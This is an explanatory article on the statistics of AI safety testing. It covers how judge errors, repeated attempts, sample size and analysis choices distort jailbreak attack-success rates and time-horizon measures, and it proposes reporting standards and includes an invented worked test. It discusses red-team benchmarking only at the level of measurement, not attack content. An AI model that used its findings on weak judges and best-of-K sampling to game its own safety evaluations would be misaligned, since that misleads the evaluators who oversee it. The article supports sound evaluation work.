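
### Errors by the judge

So far, the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected one-shot score is

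E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, both with a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different kinds of mistake:

| System | TPR | FPR | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe, and collecting more responses would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it would not reveal the problem.

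Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so the two disagreed about which model was safer. Rewording a judge's instruction can also change its verdicts.

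In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the judge moved one of eight attack methods from first place, with a 96.0% success rate, to last, with 2.7%. On one model, changing the number and arrangement of attempts turned another method's 32-point lead into a 50-point deficit, though they did not repeat the full experiment to measure chance variation.

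If the judge's error rates are known, an analyst can correct a one-shot score by solving the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, both equal to 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating the error rates from human-labelled responses and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If the judge's measured rate is 30%, the corrected estimate is zero, and about 200 labelled responses are enough to make the interval narrower than 10 points.

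The correction works badly with a weak judge. If TPR exceeds FPR by only 0.1, an error of 1 point in the score becomes 10 points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and notes that reusing one set of labelled responses for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. Systems A and B violate that assumption. An analyst who compares models should therefore have people label responses from each one.

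Best-of-K scoring makes false positives much more damaging, because the judge gets K chances to make one. In an illustration by Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. If its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of requests as successes over 50 attempts, even if the model never complies. Over 392 attempts it will count 98%, the same rate a perfect judge would report for a model that complies 1% of the time. Errors on similar responses are probably correlated, which would reduce this effect, but a judge accurate enough for a one-shot test may still be useless for a best-of-392 test.

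Nguyen and colleagues also collected 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unaltered requests. A rule that checked only for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while a language-model judge counted half of them. One researcher read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Repeated sampling seems to have exposed real failures, but the refusal-phrase rule counted more than twice as many as the researcher did. The same problem may have inflated the 83% score for unaltered requests, since incoherent responses are more common at a temperature of 2.0.

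### What a test with no failures can establish

A model may pass a safety test because it is safe, or because the test was too small to catch a rare failure. If a fraction p of responses are harmful, the probability that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest harmful response rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this old rule from medical statistics to AI safety tests. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely used test set of 520 requests, the upper bound on its harmful response rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

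The next table, based on Kaur's calculations, shows how likely a model is to pass without a single failure.

| True rate of harmful responses | 520 requests | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | <0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | <0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 requests is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. To reduce the chance of missing every failure to 5%, a test needs 299 requests if the true rate is 1% and about 30,000 if it is 0.01%.

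Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure in 520 requests. If a model's true failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while one failure shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14, and Kaur describes it as stronger evidence than one failure. This is true but easy to misread, because one failure would also favour the lower rate, since 520 requests should produce about five failures at a rate of 1%. By Kaur's formulas, the two results favour different rates and the clean result is the stronger evidence only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

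These calculations assume independent requests, but many test sets contain groups of close variants, which tend to succeed or fail together. If each group has m requests and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is usually approximated as the number of requests divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%.

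Readers also need to know what the test counted. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 requests (1.2%). But it sampled five responses to each request, and Kaur points out that the share of such responses cannot be calculated from the published figures. If each of the four requests produced between one and five of them, the share was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

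A clean result is also weak evidence about attempts unlike those in the test. Willison (2026) noted that an AI assistant's resistance to 6,000 attempted attacks did not guarantee that it would resist a more sophisticated one. The rule above gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate per attempt, but only for independent attempts of the same kind.

A more skilled test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Suppose that a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe increase by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide as much evidence if the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of requests and the safe one on 0.05%. If the team would break the safe model 85% of the time, however, its failure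 increases the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A test with a high success rate is therefore informative only if it succeeds much less often against safe models. The team's whole attempt counts as one trial, however many messages the testers send, because each message depends on the earlier ones.

### A typical user, a persistent user and a large deployment

Two hypothetical models show why a single rate is not enough to answer every safety question. Model A always complies with the same 1% of harmful requests and always refuses the rest. Model B has a 0.5% chance of complying each time it receives any harmful request.

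| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Best-of-100 rate | 1% | 39% |
| Expected harmful responses to a million different requests, asked once each | 10,000 | 5,000 |

For a typical user who asks once, the one-shot rate is the right measure, and B is safer. The test should use the product's temperature and requests like those its users make. Sampling several responses per request makes the estimate more precise, but analysts should average them rather than take a majority vote, which would make B appear to refuse everything.

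The best-of-K rate is the right measure for a persistent user, and by that measure A is much safer. Evaluators rarely know how many times someone will try, so a curve over many values of K is more useful than one number. They should also count the requests that succeed under at least one of the configurations a user could try. If one configuration succeeds on requests 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on requests 31 to 60, the better configuration scores 40%, but a user who tries both succeeds on 60%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) finds such gaps in two families of attack and warns that a developer who relies on the best configuration's score may leave other requests unprotected.

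A large deployment raises the question of whether any harmful response will occur, and how many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability of at least one harmful response to n requests as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n),

where p_i is the chance that request i produces one. If the requests are independent draws from a population with an average probability of p̄, this comes to 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, however unequal the requests are. With an average of one in a million, a million requests produce at least one harmful response with a probability of 63%. Ruling out an average that high would take a clean test of about three million requests.

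The average may also come almost entirely from requests that a test never includes. Suppose one request in 10,000 succeeds half the time and the others never do, so that a million requests would produce about 50 harmful responses. A test of 1,000 random requests has a 90% chance of containing none of the vulnerable ones, and resampling the same 1,000 requests would then never reveal the problem.

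Jones and colleagues try to forecast such risks by estimating the probability for each request in a small test and extrapolating from the ten highest estimates. They assume that the negative logarithm of the probability falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. For example, if the top 1% of requests have a probability of at least 0.1% and the top 0.1% have at least 1%, the negative logarithm falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions by a third give probabilities of 4.6% for the top 0.01% and 13% for the top 0.001%, the level that the worst of 100,000 requests would typically reach.

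In tests on requests for dangerous information, the method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 requests would obtain it. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem that a small test missed, but not to certify that a catastrophic failure won't happen. The method also assumes that users' requests resemble those in the test, and it can miss a rare kind of request that behaves differently from the rest.

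## Reporting practice and proposed standards for safety measurement

Most benchmark papers give readers no way to tell how much a result might change. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Even in those articles, an uncertainty interval may cover only the choice of questions, not the prompt template, the judge or the decoding temperature.

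### What developers and evaluators disclose

Ulurmak and Kurban also collected public figures for ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 4. They found single-attempt attack success rates for seven models but 100-attempt rates for only two, and estimated the rest from indirect evidence. The sample is small and hand-picked, and it predates the current leading models. Readers could easily mistake the estimates for measurements, because the table of scores marks only one 100-attempt rate as an estimate, while the table of sources lists eight. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite Stanford's transparency index for AI developers, in which the average score fell in 2025.

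METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, discloses much more about its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a logistic curve to each model's results. One way to write the curve is

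P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that time horizon estimates are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models succeed at more of the tasks. When METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. This could happen if the mistake made the curves too flat. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 88% of the tasks that take a person 30 minutes. Its 50% horizon is 6.2 hours if b is 0.55, but 5.0 hours, or 19% lower, if b is 0.6. A weaker model that succeeds at half of the 30-minute tasks has a horizon of 30 minutes under either curve. The strong model's horizon depends more on the curve's steepness because it lies further from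 the typical task in the test.

The steepness b also affects the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. If h is the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/b), which is about a fifth of h when b is 0.6 and a seventh when b is 0.5. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong re-analysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It also compares several growth curves that fit the data almost equally well but give very different forecasts. METR's own trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, with a doubling time of about four months.

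Measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks add further uncertainty. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that different measurement conventions could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For example, METR recruited skilled professionals, but top engineers would have been faster. It also left out people's failed attempts, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured task lengths.

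METR considers consistency the most important thing in such choices, and for some purposes it is enough. If a convention multiplies every horizon by 1.25, the doubling time stays the same. But the same convention can change whether a model appears to exceed a fixed threshold. A model with a horizon of 7 hours would have a measured horizon of 8.75 hours and appear to exceed an 8-hour limit. An error that is larger for recent models, like the one in the regularisation, also distorts the trend.

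### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. Mahale quotes the parts most relevant to interpretability. The documentation must describe the system's "general logic" and assess the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. People subject to certain automated decisions have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. None of these passages sets a standard for how consistent an explanation must be when another analyst repeats the work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties for such models.

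The main guidance in the United States is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2, a draft that focuses on measuring capabilities and was open for public comment until March 31, 2026. In one comment, researchers at Princeton urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because a model can be accurate on average and still behave inconsistently.

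A second report, AI 800-3, is about statistics. In it, NIST describes generalised linear mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation together. In a simple version, the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are

a_m − d_i,

where a_m is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty, which the analyst treats as a random draw from a wider population of questions. Fitting this to many models' answers gives an estimate of each question's difficulty and an interval for accuracy on similar questions. NIST found that such models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But analysts can estimate only the variation they have sampled. If every model received the same prompt template, no statistical method can reveal how much another template would have changed the ranking.

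NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes that includes the UK AI Security Institute, has published a best-practice document for evaluations. The document does not cover red-team tests (even automated refusal tests), tests of AI agents, or the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including AI 800-2 and a protocol by METR. Evaluators who measure attack success rates therefore need other guidance on how many attempts to make and which judge to use, either of which can reverse the result of a comparison.

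### Proposals for disclosing and testing settings

Ulurmak and Kurban propose six disclosures for any safety test:

- which behaviours count as harmful
- what the attacker can use, such as fixed prompts, feedback from the model or its weights
- the number of attempts and the rule for stopping
- the judge, and how it treats refusals and partial compliance
- the costs of the safeguards, such as refusals of harmless requests
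- the model version, system prompt, decoding settings and tools.

For models that a developer hosts, they also want the date of access, since the weights and filters can change while the product's name stays the same. These disclosures would have shown that the comparison on Llama 2 set 392 attempts per request against one. But a reader who knows every setting still doesn't know what would have happened under different ones. Ulurmak and Kurban advise evaluators to try several prompt formats and report any reversal in the ranking, but don't specify how many formats to try or how much change is acceptable.

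Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist for automatic feature explanations and add a test of stability. The checklist covers the corpus, the method for selecting example texts, the number of independent draws, the explaining model and at least one measure of stability. It omits the model that scores the explanations, which they kept fixed in their own experiments, so a researcher could complete the checklist and still leave out an important setting. The test, called the Stability Check, repeats the evaluation with one factor changed, by default the draw of texts. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance.

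The overlap threshold is very low. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.021. Two lists that share one feature have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, about 2.5 times as high. A metric could therefore pass this part of the check even if nine of the ten best features changed with every draw. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing both thresholds as a minimum condition, and anyone who wants to study individual features needs a stricter one.

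Analysts can sometimes repair scores that fail the ICC threshold by averaging several draws. If a single draw has an ICC of ρ, the average of K draws has a reliability of

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, averaging ten draws raises the reliability to 0.81. If ρ is close to zero, as it was for simulation scores, averaging hardly helps, because the data contain almost no consistent differences between features.

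In their review of interpretability research, Barez and colleagues propose measures for a wider range of methods. They recommend checking whether findings agree across seeds and whether a component's effect stays the same across paraphrases of the input. They measure consistency across paraphrases as the square of the average effect divided by the average of the squared effects. This gives 0.9 for effects of 0.2 and 0.4, but 0.2 for effects of −0.1 and 0.3, which differ in sign.

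Their measure of sensitivity to hyperparameters is

(highest result − lowest result) / average result.

The value of this sensitivity measure depends on how the analyst expresses the result. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests under one setting and 90% under another, and complies with the rest. The sensitivity of the refusal rate is 5/92.5, or 0.05, while the sensitivity of the compliance rate is 5/7.5, or 0.67, although both rates describe the same responses. The measure also tends to grow as analysts try more settings. A low value does not guarantee a stable conclusion, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a tiny change. Listing which findings held under every setting and which did not, as the review advises, is more useful than this single number.

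Mahale's filing rule applies directly to a claim. The analyst lists every defensible combination of choices and publishes the code that turns each result into a claim. π* is the share of combinations that lead to the most common claim, and the analyst may file that claim at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α.

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 0.2, requires at least 80% of the combinations to agree. In the study of circuits in GPT-2 small, π* was 41%, so the evidence did not meet this requirement.

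If 80% of combinations support one claim and the remaining 20% all support another, two analysts who choose combinations at random will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Mahale counted a disagreement rate above 20% as a sign of instability, so the same evidence could pass the filing rule and still be unstable by that standard. A tolerance of 0.1 would prevent this by limiting the disagreement rate to at most 19%.

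The rule also counts every combination equally, so its result depends on which combinations the analyst lists. Suppose mean ablation supports the claim "early layers" and resample ablation supports "late layers". With one version of each, neither claim has a majority. An analyst who lists four versions of mean ablation and one of resample ablation gets 80% for "early layers" and can report that claim. Vaguer claims also pass more easily. The broadest statement in Mahale's study had only two possible versions and reached 73%.

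Failed analyses raise a similar problem. More than half of the combinations in Mahale's grid produced no circuit, and π* leaves them out. Counting them as not supporting the leading claim would lower its share from 41% to 20%. Mahale's protocol requires analysts to report how many combinations they discarded, but a regulator would also have to decide how to count them.

### A worked report for an invented safety test

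Suppose a developer will release a new assistant only if it responds harmfully to fewer than 2% of harmful requests when a user asks once. The developer also wants to know whether the new model is safer than the current one. Before testing, the evaluators group the settings by function.

| Role of the setting | Settings in this test | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the quantity | Number of attempts, temperature, system prompt, whether partial compliance counts as harmful | Use one attempt and the product's own temperature and system prompt. Report partial compliance both ways, because the release rule does not mention it |
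| Controls accuracy | Limit on response length, choice of judge | Raise the limit until the rate stops changing. Compare the judges with human labels |
| Selects a random draw | Requests, seed, three equivalent wordings | Average over them and give an interval |

In a trial run, the measured rate of harmful responses was 0.8% with a limit of 200 tokens and 1.6% with limits of 1,000 and 2,000, because the harmful part of a response often came late. The evaluators therefore use 1,000 tokens. They send 20,000 requests to each model in each wording, and two judges label every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from the new model, then from the current one.

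| What counts as harmful | Judge | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | A | 0.8 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.4 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Full compliance only | B | 0.9 / 1.3 | 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.5 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.3 |
| Full or partial compliance | A | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Full or partial compliance | B | 1.9 / 1.7 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 2.2 / 1.8 |

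The new model's rate ranges from 0.8% to 2.6%, and it passes the threshold in 9 of the 12 settings. Its rate is lower than the current model's in 5 settings and higher in 7, so which model has the lower rate depends on the setting.

These totals don't show that the new model complies fully less often than the current model but partially more often. If only full compliance counts, the new model passes in all six settings and does better than the current model in five. If partial compliance also counts, it passes in three and does worse than the current model in all six. Further testing will not settle whether partial compliance is harmful enough to delay the release, so the developer has to decide.

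If partial compliance counts, the result also depends on the judge. Averaged over the wordings, the rate is 1.9% with judge A and 2.2% with judge B. With 20,000 independent requests, a rate near 2% has a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points, so even judge A's figure is not a clear pass. The evaluators would learn more from human labels on a random sample of each model's responses than from another 20,000 requests, because the labels could show which judge is more accurate.

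### A finding that held across 72 settings

Varying many settings can also strengthen a finding. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a method for counting the important directions in a model's activations. Rotating the coordinates of these activations and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a count that describes what the model does should not change either.

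The method, called parallel analysis, shuffles each neuron's values across the tokens of a text, which destroys the correlations between neurons. It then counts the directions in the real data that have more variance than those in the shuffled data. If all the variation lies in one neuron, shuffling leaves its variance unchanged, so no direction stands out and the count is zero. A 45-degree rotation splits that variation equally between two perfectly correlated neurons. Shuffling now removes the correlation and roughly halves the largest variance, so the count becomes one, although only the coordinates have changed.

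Karasan rotated the activations of five small language models in this way. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of texts. The procedure also used the count to decide whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and 26% of these decisions changed.

Karasan tested whether this finding depended on the details of the method by trying all 72 combinations of three numbers of shuffles, three thresholds, two counting rules and four ways of choosing or combining layers. The median share of texts with a changed count stayed between 86% and 99%, which shows that none of these choices caused the effect in the cases tested. However, Karasan designed this check after seeing the main results and used only four pairings of a model with a type of text, with one rotation each. The 72 results also come from the same texts, so they are not independent confirmations.

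Rerunning the analysis with a new seed, by contrast, changed the count for a median of 6% of texts and changed none of 1,200 decisions. An analyst who tested only the seed would have concluded that the decisions were completely stable. Any stability check that varies only the random draw has this weakness.

### Objections to multiverse reporting

The most practical objection is the amount of work required, but many settings can share the same responses. In the invented test, only a change in wording requires new responses. Each judge labels each response once, and both definitions of harm use the same labels. Testing two models on 20,000 requests with three wordings therefore takes 120,000 responses, compared with 480,000 if all 12 settings used new ones.

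AI agents can also do much of the work. Gao and Xiao (2026) used them in *When AI Analysts Disagree* to re-analyse ten published studies from a management journal. One agent listed the possible choices, another removed those it judged invalid, a third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the work. Each paper took hours and cost tens of dollars. The main conclusion kept its direction in most of the valid analyses for nine of the ten studies, but it stayed statistically significant in most of them for only two.

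These savings apply to existing data. A safety test still needs new responses and human labels, which may cost far more than the analysis. Agents may also overlook the same options. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse one dataset, and they tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their results converged, mostly because they copied the reports' methods. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence that the list of choices is complete.

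Another objection is that a multiverse can include bad analyses. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that researchers often treat options as interchangeable when some are clearly worse or answer a different question. Including such options can hide a real effect or, in a safety test, a real failure. In the invented test, someone could add the 200-token limit as another defensible option. If it halves every rate, the new model passes in all 12 added settings, and the share of settings it passes rises from 9 of 12 (75%) to 21 of 24 (88%). The model would then satisfy an 80% rule only because the shorter limit had cut off harmful text.

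Evaluators can reduce this risk by excluding options before they see the results and publishing their reasons. In Gao and Xiao's procedure, an agent rated every choice before anyone ran the analyses. For three of the ten papers, it rejected the option that produced the paper's headline result. The agent may have been right, but other experts could reasonably disagree, so readers also need to see the rejected options and their results.

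Standardisation makes results easier to compare, but it can make everyone repeat the same error. If every researcher applied parallel analysis to the same model in its original coordinates, the counts would nearly always agree but would still depend on those coordinates. A standard would be safer if it required a common protocol and a few departures from it, chosen to test the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

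Multiverse reporting is also a poor fit for some tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure what a model can do with the best available help. If a model completes a dangerous task in one harness out of 12, it has the capability, but an average across the harnesses would hide this. Evaluators should look for the strongest method and report how many methods they tried, how much compute they used and which tools the model had.

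Picking the best of many results tends to overstate the chosen method's success rate. Suppose evaluators test 12 methods on 100 tasks each, and every method has a true success rate of 50%. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 58% on average. Retesting the top-scoring method on new tasks removes this bias. If every method fails, the evaluators still cannot conclude that the model lacks the capability, because someone may later find a better method.

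### Exploratory research and release decisions

Requiring a full grid for every interpretability paper would prevent a lot of useful research. Someone looking for a new circuit cannot list every relevant choice in advance, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies. For exploratory work, it seems reasonable to ask researchers to publish their settings and code, repeat the analysis with new samples, and vary the one or two choices most likely to change the conclusion. Other researchers can then test the finding as a hypothesis.

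Release decisions need a stricter standard, because a mistake may harm people before anyone corrects it. Before testing begins, evaluators should choose the quantity to measure, the threshold, the list of settings and the reasons for excluding any of them. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend also fixing the number of attempts in advance, since a developer who chooses it afterwards can pick the number that gives the most favourable result.

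The evaluators also need to decide in advance what to do if different settings lead to different conclusions. A majority rule is reasonable for a claim about how a model works, if mistakes in either direction are about equally serious. It is less suitable for a safety threshold, because a setting in which the model fails may match how real people use it. Averaging the rates for the three wordings in the invented test is fair only if the wordings are interchangeable. If most customers used the third wording, its rates of up to 2.6% would matter more than the lower rates for the other two.

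Ulurmak and Kurban also want reports to state who ran the test, what access they had and how they managed conflicts of interest. A developer that chooses the settings and benefits from a pass may favour convenient options without meaning to. Independent evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing the settings themselves, or by rerunning a random sample of the developer's settings and adding some of their own.
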